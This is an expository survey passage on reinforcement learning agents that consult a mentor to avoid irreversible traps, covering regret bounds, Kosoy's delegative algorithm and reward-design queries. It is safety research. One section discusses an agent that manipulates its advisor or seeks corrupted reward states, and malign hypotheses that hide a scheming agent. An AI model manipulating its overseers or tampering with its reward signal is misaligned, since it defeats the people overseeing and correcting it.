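# Learning from a mentor: safety guarantees in reinforcement learning with and without Bayesian inference

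## Irreversible errors and why an agent needs outside help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward, and over many steps the agent comes to favor actions that bring high rewards. Most of the mathematics behind this method depends on the assumption that the agent can recover from any error, so it can try everything often enough that early losses stop mattering. This assumption fails for a surgical robot or a spacecraft, because some of its errors are permanent.

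Since 2017, a small body of theory has studied one remedy, which is to give the agent a mentor (a person or an already trusted program) that it can consult before committing to an action. The aim is to prove that such an agent stays safe, earns about as much reward as the mentor would, and asks for help less and less often. All but a few of the proofs use Bayesian inference, in which the agent keeps a probability for each model of the world it considers possible.

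### A room with two doors

A robot stands in a room with a left door and a right door, each of which locks behind the robot once it goes through. The robot earns a reward of 1 at every step behind one door, for as long as it runs, and 0 at every step behind the other or in the room itself. This example is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts: states (the room and the two places beyond it), actions, a reward at each step, and a transition rule that gives the next state, possibly at random, based only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, such as "go left" or "toss a coin", that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation.

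Researchers add up the rewards in one of two ways. One is to fix a horizon of T steps and take the plain sum. With T = 1,000, the good door yields 999 and the bad one 0. The other is to let the run go on forever and discount later rewards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1, and the sum is multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1. The good door then has value (1 − γ)(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = γ, or 0.99 if γ is 0.99. A γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight.

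Regret is the reward that an agent loses compared with a reference policy, traditionally the best policy for that environment. Theorists want regret to be sublinear, meaning that the average loss per step goes to zero as the horizon grows. Regret of √T after T steps meets this standard, reaching about 32 after a thousand steps and 1,000 after a million. The robot behind the bad door does not meet it, since its regret is 999 after a thousand steps and 999,999 after a million. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret must grow at least linearly. Well-informed agents can fall into traps too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) notes that in an environment that does not allow recovery, even the policy that is optimal for discounted reward may have linear regret in the undiscounted sum, because it can take an early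 reward that leads to losses much later.

### Heaven or Hell

The robot's problem is trivial if it knows which door is which, so suppose it does not. In world A, Heaven (the good place) is on the left and Hell (the bad place) is on the right. In world B, they are swapped. Let p be the probability that the robot goes left. Its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) in world A and p(T − 1) in world B. These add up to T − 1, so whatever p is, the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one of the worlds. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the robot must make its only choice before it has anything to learn from.

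Extreme caution does not help either. If the robot can also stay in the room for a reward of ½ per step, a robot that never opens a door loses about T/2 in both worlds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this problem "Heaven or Hell" and explains that the agent can neither neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, nor risk it, because it might lead to disaster.

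The example predates the literature on mentors. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) gave two environments in which the first output decides all later reward, and showed that no single policy can do well in both. This was awkward for his theory, which was meant to provide one agent for every computable environment. He returned to the point in his 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, which later authors cite for the general statement. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) write in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that worst-case regret is linear in general classes of environments "because the agent can get caught in a trap". Kosoy's version needs only two states and two actions. In one environment, the first action keeps a reward of 1 coming and the second leads to a state where the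 reward is 0 forever. The other environment swaps the two actions. A guarantee of low regret therefore needs further assumptions, even when there are only two possible environments and both are simple.

### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that researchers have made into three families.

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every error. In episodic learning, the environment returns to its starting state at regular intervals. In a communicating MDP, every state is reachable from every other. For environments that are not MDPs, Leike and colleagues require that an agent can still get most of the value if it follows the worst possible policy up to some moment and then switches to the best one. Given this condition and a suitable discount, they prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random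 from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. In the room with two doors, the assumption means that the doors open from both sides. A robot that picks the wrong door can walk back and take the other, losing two steps however long the run is.

Assuming that every error is reversible is reasonable for a video game. Kosoy objects that in other settings, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret over broad classes of environments keep exploring at random and so eventually enter every trap they come across. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that an algorithm that expects Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, whereas one that expects every error to be reversible can fail completely when an error is not, because its designers left out that case. Letting the agent make its fatal errors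 in a simulator works only as far as the simulator is faithful, and Plaut and colleagues expect a sufficiently general agent to meet situations in deployment that no laboratory training prepared it for.

A second family of results gives the agent prior knowledge. Much of this work uses constrained MDPs, in which the agent must maximize reward while satisfying a safety constraint. Some papers assume that the agent knows the constraint exactly. Others assume less about the constraint but give the agent periodic resets and a policy it knows to be safe. Kosoy considers prior knowledge a modest requirement in itself, since people already have it for any task they can do. The hard part is getting it into the machine. Someone can write it down as a formal specification, or the agent can get it from a person while it works. Kosoy prefers the second because human knowledge is complex and partly intuitive.

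The third way out, outside help, is also an assumption, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their own work is not immune to Heaven or Hell. They defend the assumption on practical grounds, since a doctor who oversees an AI surgeon, or a backup driver in an autonomous car, is often there already. The papers differ in how good the mentor must be. Kosoy requires an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes a best action with at least some small probability. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who is far from optimal, but they guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. An agent that follows its mentor into Hell therefore has zero regret.

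### What the mentor does, and what a theorem can promise

Models differ in what happens when the agent asks for help. In Kosoy's model, the advisor acts in the agent's place, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The mentor in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also selects the action when the agent defers. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor only shows what they would do in the current state, and the agent then acts for itself. The difference is slight for the robot at the doors, since it will do as it is told. It matters more over a long run, because an agent that keeps control of its actions can ask a question purely to learn and still carry out its own plan.

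A mentor may also watch the whole time and step in unasked, so that the agent does not have to judge when it needs help. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer this arrangement when people can trust the mentor to recognize danger as it arises, because it interferes least with a competent agent. They doubt that this condition often holds in complex environments. A person may never carry out some disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is long and strange, and may still fail to recognize the danger when a machine begins the same sequence. A mentor who intervenes therefore has to foresee where the agent's actions lead, while one who acts on request only needs to act safely. Almost all the theorems that follow concern mentors who wait for the agent to ask.

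The most familiar guarantee for an agent with a mentor's help is low regret. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, while Plaut and colleagues measure it against the mentor. Cohen and Hutter state their guarantee in terms of the value of the agent's policy, which is its expected discounted reward from the present on. They prove that, in the limit, this value is at least as high as the mentor's and may exceed it.

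Other guarantees concern safety alone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, where catastrophe means any irreparable harm, large or small. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these numbers, so a low average risk does not ensure survival. Suppose an agent runs a risk of 1/T at each of T steps. The average risk goes to zero as T grows, so the total loss is sublinear, but the chance of surviving the run is (1 − 1/T)^T, or about 37% for large T. If the risk is instead 1/T² per step, the chance of survival is 99.9% at T = 1,000 and approaches 100% as T grows. Safety guarantees therefore aim for a subconstant total loss, which is one that shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

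The remaining guarantee is that the agent seldom asks for help: the number of queries is sublinear in T, or the probability of asking goes to zero. The difficulty is achieving this together with the other guarantees. On its own it is worthless, because an agent that never asks satisfies it but must still choose between the two unmarked doors without help. Safety alone is nearly as easy to achieve, since an agent that asks at every step is exactly as safe as its mentor, but it never learns to act without them. Kosoy observes that such an agent's reward may also be poor compared with that of the best policy, because an advisor who picks at random among harmless actions can meet all the requirements, and an agent that always delegates to that advisor would keep acting at random.

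### One history or two

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee on value and the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues on regret compare the agent with the mentor from different points. Cohen and Hutter consider the situation the agent has reached and compare how well the agent and the mentor would each do from there. Plaut and colleagues run the two separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards.

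Suppose the mentor knows which door leads to Heaven, but the robot takes the door to Hell. One way to measure regret is to compare the robot's reward at each step with what the mentor would earn from the same state. From the second step on, the robot is in Hell, where the mentor would also earn 0, so the gap is zero at every later step and the robot appears to perform faultlessly. If the mentor and the robot are instead run separately, the mentor is in Heaven from the second step while the robot is in Hell, and the regret over 1,000 steps is 999. Plaut and colleagues define regret in an MDP in this second way, as the mentor's expected reward on its own sequence of states minus the agent's expected reward on its own sequence.

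Some researchers defend comparing the agent with the best it could do from its own history. In 2000, Hutter proposed counting the first step of his heaven-and-hell example as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards. He thought this fairer because the agent had too little information to decide correctly. Asymptotic optimality uses the same idea. It requires the difference between the best achievable value and the agent's value, both measured from the present history, to go to zero over time. An agent can meet this requirement in very general environments, where low regret is unattainable. The requirement also has odd consequences. Cohen, Catt and Hutter remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives no reward afterwards,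 yet counts as asymptotically optimal.

Hutter's fairness is the right standard for assigning blame but a poor one for deciding whether to let a machine operate on a patient, where the whole concern is a single uninformed error. Plaut and colleagues place Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee among those that take the agent's earlier errors as given, which seems correct. Such a guarantee needs a separate safety theorem, and Cohen and Hutter prove one. They show that, with high probability, their agent does not itself cause certain kinds of event that have never happened before.

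### Learning from the mentor's answers

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. When evidence arrives, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of that evidence under the hypothesis, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior.

In this example, the robot again starts with a prior of ½ on each world, and it waits in the room while it asks the mentor. The mentor remembers the building imperfectly and names the Heaven door with probability 0.9 at each request, independently of earlier answers. If the mentor first says "left", world A gets ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and world B gets ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, so after rescaling the posterior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If the mentor keeps saying "left", the probability of A quickly approaches 1. The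 last column gives the regret the robot should expect over 1,000 steps if it then goes left, not counting the time spent asking.

| Answers, all "left" | Probability of Heaven on the left | Risk of Hell on the left | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 499.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 99.9 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 12.2 |
| 3 | 99.86% | 0.14% | 1.4 |

A robot ordered to accept at most a 1% risk of Hell would ask its mentor three times before going through a door, so it would never have to try a door to find out where it leads.

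All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A mentor who had learned the floor plan from a mirror image might name the wrong door nine times out of ten. The robot has no hypothesis for such a mentor, so three answers of "left" would make it 99.86% sure that Heaven is on the left, when Heaven is very likely on the right. More questions would only make it surer, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the robot had given the mirrored mentor a prior of 5%, it could never have become more than 95% sure of either door, however often it asked, and its 1% rule would have kept it in the room. A wider set of hypotheses protects the agent from false confidence, but it can also leave a doubt that the mentor's answers do not remove.

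Cohen and Hutter require the agent's set of world-models to include the real environment and its set of mentor-models to include the mentor's real policy. They can make the first requirement nearly harmless by using an enormous set of computable world-models, but then nobody can compute the posterior in practice. Kosoy uses a finite list of pairs, each made up of a possible environment and a possible advisor. Plaut and colleagues use no posterior over worlds, but they still make a similar assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows. They add that belonging to this class implies nothing about how good the policy is.

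Unlike real agents, the robot in the room knew that it was standing at a fork. A long run may contain thousands of ordinary steps and one unmarked step that matters. If the agent asks for help at 100 steps picked at random out of 1,000, it misses that step nine times out of ten. A mentor is therefore of little use to an agent that cannot tell when it needs one, which is why Plaut and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, call permission to ask for help insufficient on its own. One way to decide when to ask is to use a posterior. The agent acts if its intended action is safe under all the hypotheses that still have appreciable probability, and otherwise it asks. This requires a prior that contains the true world or something close to it, and an agent that can compute or approximate the posterior. In the 2024 paper, the agent does not use a posterior and instead asks when its situation is too unlike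 those in which the mentor has already answered.

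## Delegating actions to an advisor: Kosoy's regret bounds, 2017 to 2019

Kosoy traces the idea of letting a reinforcement learner ask for help to a 1997 report by J. Clouse. She knew of no proof that such an agent could keep its regret low in an environment with traps, and she developed one between 2017 and 2019. She calls the mentor an advisor. Her first results rely on strong assumptions about the advisor, and her later ones on weaker assumptions. She recommends this approach in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, where she suggests making as many simplifying assumptions as a solution needs, provided some of the core difficulty remains, and then relaxing them.

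### An advisor who knows the reward

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kosoy describes an agent that knows neither its environment nor the reward it should earn, and an advisor that knows both. When the agent delegates a step, it sees the advisor's action but never a reward, so it has to infer what is valuable from the advisor's choices, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The agent starts with a prior over a possibly infinite list of hypotheses that must include the truth. The environment does not have to be an MDP.

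This generality requires a strong assumption about the advisor, who must be more likely to take the best action than any other and must almost never take a disastrous one. Kosoy gives an example with three actions. The first leads into a trap, the second earns a reward of 0, and the third earns 1. The horizon t is the number of steps over which rewards still count for much despite discounting, roughly 1/(1 − γ). The advisor's chance of taking the first action must fall faster than exp(−t^(2/3)) as t grows. The advisor must also prefer the third action to the second, but the margin only has to exceed a quantity of order t^(−1/3), which is 1% for a horizon of a million steps.

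This advisor is safe but earns only about half the available reward. An agent that does not know which action is which has six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three roles. It delegates for about t^(2/3) steps, or 10,000 out of a million, then repeats the action the advisor took most often and ends up with nearly all the reward. This delegation period is long enough because detecting a preference of size t^(−1/3) takes about t^(2/3) observations.

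A commenter on the post explains why the exponent is 2/3. The agent acts alone when the expected loss from doing so is below a threshold. If the threshold is proportional to t^(−1/x), the total loss over the horizon from acting alone is proportional to t^(1−1/x), and the total loss from delegating to an imperfect advisor is proportional to t^(2/x). A lower threshold reduces the first and increases the second. They balance at x = 3, where both are proportional to t^(2/3).

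The condition implies that the advisor in some sense knows the true environment, which no person does. Kosoy therefore adds a version in which the advisor acts on beliefs. If the agent's prior treats these beliefs as well calibrated, the agent eventually does about as well as anyone could with the advisor's knowledge. It may still enter a trap that the advisor had no reason to suspect.

### A merely sane advisor

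*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, October 2017) lets the agent observe the reward and restricts the environment to finite MDPs. In return, the advisor no longer has to favor the best action. It only has to take a nearly optimal action with some minimum probability and avoid actions that give up long-term value. The bound on total regret rises from the order of t^(2/3) to t^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is a rise from 10,000 to about 32,000 over a million steps.

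The 2019 paper's exact definition uses the value of taking a given action and then continuing optimally, in the limit as γ approaches 1. A temporary loss does not affect this limit, since a few missed rewards are negligible over an endless run, but the loss from a trap remains. An action is safe if no other action has a higher value in this limit. An advisor is ε-sane if, in every state, they take only safe actions and have a probability above ε of taking one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. For the robot in the room with two doors, waiting is safe because the robot can still go to Heaven later. An advisor who waits 95% of the time and otherwise takes the door to Heaven is therefore ε-sane for any ε below 5%.

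The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent knows the starting state and the reward of each state. The agent has N hypotheses, each pairing an environment with an advisor that is ε-sane for that environment, and one of these hypotheses must be true.

### The rule for delegating

The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling, in which the agent follows the best policy for a randomly drawn hypothesis for an interval of time and then draws again. Because the posterior probabilities serve as weights, plausible hypotheses get frequent trials and implausible ones few. In an environment with traps a single trial can be fatal, so Kosoy adds a check before each action:

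1. The agent starts with equal probability on all N hypotheses, and draws a new one every T steps.
2. At each step it looks up the action that is best under the hypothesis it drew.
3. It goes through every hypothesis still on its list and asks whether the advisor described there would ever take this action in this state. If the answer is no for even one of them, it delegates. Otherwise it acts.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's action.
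5. It removes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the rest.

If step 5 removes the hypothesis the agent is following, then for the rest of the interval the agent takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates when no action passes.

The agent assumes the advisor is sane, so it treats any action the advisor might take as safe and never calculates whether the action leads to a trap. It only needs to be confident that the advisor could take the action in the current state, which it can infer from the advisor's behavior in other states. Kosoy made this point to correct Byrnes, who had first summarized the rule as restricting the agent to actions it has seen the advisor take. The regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses, but it would grow with the number of states if the agent had to see each state again before acting in it, as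 Kosoy adds in a discussion under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019).

### Two worlds that disagree about one lever

Suppose a machine has a green lever and a red one. Pulling the green lever makes it run slowly for one step, for a reward of ½. The agent starts out believing that two worlds are equally likely, and they differ only in what the red lever does. In the fragile world, it permanently breaks the machine, and every later reward is 0. In the sturdy world, it makes the machine run fast for one step, for a reward of 1. A sane advisor never pulls the red lever in the fragile world. In the sturdy world, suppose the advisor pulls the red lever 20% of the time and the green one 80%.

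With posterior sampling alone, the agent would have an even chance of drawing the sturdy world first and pulling the red lever at once, which would destroy the machine in the fragile world. Kosoy's agent makes the same plan but delegates, because the fragile world, in which the advisor never pulls the red lever, is still on its list. If the advisor pulls red, the probability of the fragile world drops to zero and the agent can pull red by itself from then on. If the advisor pulls green, the probability of the sturdy world falls from 50% to 0.4/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 44%. After 10 green answers it is 9.7%, and after 21 it is 0.9%. If η is 1%, the agent then removes the sturdy world from its list and pulls green forever. In intervals when the agent has drawn the fragile world, it plans to pull green. The advisor might do that in either world, so the agent does not delegate.

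If the machine is sturdy, the advisor earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6 per step. After seeing the advisor pull the red lever once, the agent earns 1 at every step. It can outperform its advisor because it uses the advisor's choices to learn which actions are safe and then picks the best of them itself. But in 0.9% of runs the advisor would pull green 21 times in a row, and an agent that then gave up on the red lever would earn ½ per step, less than the advisor.

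### The bound and its four terms

Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the maximum possible reward that the agent loses. Averaged over the N hypotheses, it is at most a constant times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²)(1/ε + |A|),

where |A| is the number of actions and t̄ is a measure of how much an error costs when it is not fatal. The first term covers the chance that the agent removes the true hypothesis from its list. The second covers recoverable errors whose cost extends beyond the interval in which the agent makes them. The third is the price of following wrong hypotheses, and the last is the price of delegating. A smaller η reduces the first term and increases the last two, while a larger T reduces the second and also increases the last two. Kosoy makes η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink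 at the same rate, and the regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Leaving out the constant, this is 0.1 for a horizon of 10,000 steps and 0.01 for a horizon of 100 million. Theorists say such an agent has "no regret" in the limit, meaning that this share goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The total loss still grows, in this example from 1,000 rewards to a million. With high probability, the number of delegations over the whole run is of the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4), or 10 for the shorter horizon and 100 for the longer, again without constants. However, the constant in the regret bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), so doubling the list of hypotheses nearly triples the bound, and the theorem guarantees little for an agent with a long list.

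The proof limits the number of delegations by tracking how much each one reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy. An agent with N equally likely hypotheses starts with an uncertainty of ln N. Whenever it delegates, the advisor would take the planned action with probability above ε under at least one hypothesis on its list, and would never take it under at least one other. Each hypothesis on the list has a probability of at least η. Kosoy shows that seeing the advisor's choice therefore reduces the uncertainty by at least about ηε on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηε). Her exact formula allows about 880 delegations in the lever example, where the agent never needs more than 21. A similar argument covers the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses. If the best policy for the true hypothesis would earn more than the agent can expect from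 following a randomly drawn hypothesis, the rewards it receives help to tell the hypotheses apart.

The argument requires exact posteriors, but the agent distorts its posterior whenever it removes a hypothesis. Kosoy therefore first analyzes an imaginary setting in which the agent is told the true hypothesis whenever it would otherwise discard it. The imaginary and real settings differ only if the agent discards the true hypothesis, which has probability at most η(N − 1). This also gives a safety guarantee that is easier to interpret than the regret bound. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent never takes an action that the real advisor would not take, and so never gives up long-term value.

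### Why the agent must know the discount

Both η and T depend on γ, so the designer has to choose the discount before the run. Kosoy's algorithm is not "anytime", the term for an algorithm that works for every horizon without this information. In the lever example with η at 1%, the agent has a 0.9% chance of giving up on a sturdy machine's red lever, and if it does, it loses half of all later rewards. The expected loss is 46 rewards over 10,000 steps and 46,000 over 10 million, so it grows linearly. To make it sublinear, the designer has to lower η for longer horizons, which makes the agent ask more often before it gives up on a hypothesis.

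A reader of the first 2017 post objected that an advisor who chooses at random but favors better actions has some chance of entering a trap, and that any fixed chance of a trap means linear regret. Kosoy answered that her theorems concern a family of policies for both the advisor and the agent, one for each horizon, and that the chance of a trap goes to zero as the horizon grows. The merely sane advisor avoids this difficulty by never entering traps, but the agent's own tolerance for risk still has to shrink as the horizon grows.

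### Corrupt states and malign hypotheses

So far, the agent could trust the reward signal and the advisor. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if at least one of them is no longer reliable, for example because someone has sabotaged the channel between them and the agent, or because the agent has manipulated the advisor. An agent that trusts its reward signal regardless has an incentive to seek out a corrupt state in which the signal is always 1.

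In the October 2017 post, Kosoy handles this by changing the hypotheses. Each hypothesis now also specifies which states are corrupt, and the agent replaces all of these with a single state that it cannot leave and where the reward is 0. This makes corruption a trap, and the earlier theorem applies with the same rate. The advisor must be sane in uncorrupted states and must never move from one of them to a corrupt state. There must also be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption, so the agent loses little reward by avoiding it. Two hypotheses may differ on which states are corrupt, but they must assign the same reward to any situation that is uncorrupted under both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that this result is missing from the 2019 paper only for lack of space. It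 adds that the protection against traps extends to harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

A different problem is that a large enough prior may include a malign hypothesis, one that itself contains a scheming agent. This hypothesis gains probability by predicting correctly for a long time, then makes a false prediction when believing it would lead the real agent to do something irreversible. Kosoy argues that delegation protects against this. The malign hypothesis and the true one then differ on which actions are safe, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's action is evidence against the malign hypothesis. This works only if the agent is still considering the true hypothesis at that moment. In her first 2017 post, Kosoy expects some protection against an adversary who controls part of the prior, but leaves open how much the adversary could slow the agent's learning.

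### Whether such an advisor exists

Kosoy calls the assumptions about the advisor unrealistic for humans. One difficulty arises when a catastrophe is already approaching. Any delay then risks permanent loss, so a sane advisor would have to take the best countermeasures at once, but people want a powerful AI precisely for dangers they cannot handle themselves. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) therefore divides the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. The advisor must be sane in the safe states but is allowed to lose some long-term value in the dangerous ones. The regret bound then depends on how fast the advisor loses this value and on how long the best policy takes to end the danger.

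A reader of Kosoy's forum posts asked why anyone should assume that an advisor can avoid all catastrophic actions, since this seems to require understanding much of what the agent is doing. Kosoy conceded that a person who acts sanely on their own may be unable to take over sanely from a machine halfway through a plan, because they do not know the reasoning behind it. She proposed that the advisor normally write down their reasoning in a diary before acting on a complicated plan. An agent limited to what the advisor might do would then have to keep the diary too. The reader replied with the example of an agent building a nuclear reactor for an advisor who does not understand reactors. Kosoy answered that this advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation, so the agent would not either.

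The diary is an informal idea, and Kosoy has acknowledged that it is not enough by itself, because an agent could fill it with every argument for a plan and none against. The reactor example also exposes a gap between real people and the formal condition, which requires the advisor to be sane in every state of the MDP. The agent takes only steps that the advisor might take, but it can combine them into a sequence that the advisor would almost never produce, and so reach states where nobody has observed the advisor's behavior. When another critic asked whether delegation is any safer than having a person review every action, Kosoy replied that the present version more or less does the same thing with fewer reviews. She hopes to replace the all-or-nothing condition with a looser one, which would allow the advisor to lose long-term value, but only slowly. An agent whose policy stays close enough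 to the advisor's, by a suitable statistical measure, would then also lose it slowly.

Michael Cohen, of Cohen and Hutter, raised a different objection in a comment on the October 2017 post. One step in a proof assumes, without loss of generality, that every state is reachable from the starting state. Cohen concluded that the theorem seemed to cover only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to where it was, and therefore excluded traps. He appears to have misread the assumption, which removes states that the agent could never enter. A trap is a state that the agent can enter but not leave. The broken machine is reachable from the working one, so it stays in the model.

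The restriction to finite MDPs matters. In *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments* (2017), Kosoy constructs two environments with sane advisors that no agent can learn to handle. The agent fails because of small losses far in the future, which a sane advisor does not have to avoid. For broader settings, she has suggested another assumption, that the advisor never strays so far from the best path that getting back would take too long. When someone objected that this is usually impossible in the real world, she answered that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences. This is plausible for everyday decisions, but it gives little reassurance about the rare action that only looks reasonable.

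### Asking about the reward function

Kosoy's 2019 agent is given the reward function from the start, but people who write reward functions often leave something out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) studies a Bayesian agent that asks its designer about the reward function rather than about actions. In one example, an assistant books flights for Alice, who likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from a sample list. The assistant never picks an overnight flight during this process, so she forgets to penalize overnight flights, and on its next task the assistant books a cheap one.

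The method builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the probability that a designer who wants r* writes down w is proportional to exp(β × the true reward, according to r*, of the behavior that w produces in the training environment), where β measures how reliably the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over r*. However, the agent learns only that the $7 flight is best from Alice's final choice. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have it ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. The agent learns how she feels about flying overnight when she chooses the second, even though neither flight is the best on the list.

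The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward function. The subtraction rules out questions that Alice would answer more or less at random. Kosoy's agent instead asks only when it cannot confirm that an action is safe, and Kosoy proves that the answer must then be informative.

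Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects that the agent should approach or avoid. In most experiments the agent considered a million possible reward functions. They measured its regret in 100 new environments after each of 20 questions. Small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions, and actively chosen ones reduced it further. A procedure that needed little computation and built each question one option at a time performed as well as a search through 10,000 random questions. Questions about simple linear reward functions could also teach the agent a true reward function with hundreds of interactions between features. When realizability failed because the agent wrongly assumed that the true function was linear, it became confident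 but still had high regret.

In these experiments, a simulated designer answered the agent's questions using the same formula, with the same β, that the agent used to interpret the answers. Real people may fit the formula less well, and Mindermann and colleagues list user studies as future work. The method also cannot learn how much a feature matters if the feature never occurs in training. If the training environment had no lava, the agent cannot learn from Alice's answers how bad lava is. It asks questions only during training, so it has no rule for stopping to ask when it first encounters lava.

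## Exploring only through the mentor: the Mentee agent, 2020 to 2021

Kosoy's theorem covers finite MDPs. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues allow any environment whose probabilities a program can compute, including environments that depend on the whole history. They prove that an agent that explores enough to guarantee optimal behavior in the long run will end up destroyed or incapacitated. They then describe an agent, Mentee, that leaves all its exploration to a mentor.

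### Optimal from wherever it stands

Asymptotic optimality, the standard that even an agent in a trap can meet, has a strong and a weak form. The strong form requires the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value to shrink to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. The weak form only requires the average gap over time to shrink to zero. Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and a second pays out one time in three. An agent that plays the worse machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops making bad choices, so it is not strongly optimal. It is still weakly optimal because those choices make up a shrinking share of the total.

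Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, and so is BayesExp, which explores in bursts whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, is strongly optimal. No deterministic agent can be strongly optimal, but a random one can explore infinitely often while its chance of exploring at any given step goes to zero.

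Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, so a proof that even this requirement leads to ruin is stronger than the earlier warnings about traps.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined because any simple definition, such as "all later rewards are 0", is open to objections. For instance, an agent might have a copy of itself running elsewhere after the original stops receiving rewards. Their theorem applies to every event that someone could in principle specify as a set of histories, so it covers destruction under any such definition.

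The paper says an event stays accessible if two conditions hold. First, a kind of situation that a program can recognize must keep recurring forever. Second, some computable course of action, followed from that situation for a fixed number of steps, must cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise the event has become inaccessible, and an agent that can no longer cause its own destruction counts as incapacitated. The word "incapacitated" suits a person or an autopilot, since either would have to lose a great deal of ability before self-destruction became impossible. It suits a chess program less well, as the paper concedes, and it would also cover an agent whose surroundings people had made permanently safe.

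According to the theorem, under one assumption about the environment, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible if the agent is strongly optimal. The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it passes a high-voltage switch every day, touches it three times, and never touches it again. A second environment is identical to the real one until the fourth touch, after which every reward is the maximum. This environment is also computable, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too. Since the agent never touches the switch a fourth time, it behaves the same way in both environments. But in the second it passes up the highest possible value every day, so the gap between its value and the best value never closes. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must touch the switch infinitely often. The same argument applies to any computable course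 of action, of any length, in any recurring situation.

If one of these courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and at most a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Its chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero. The same conclusion holds for weakly optimal agents as long as the dangerous opportunity continues to arise in a positive share of all steps.

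One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Two premises in dispute

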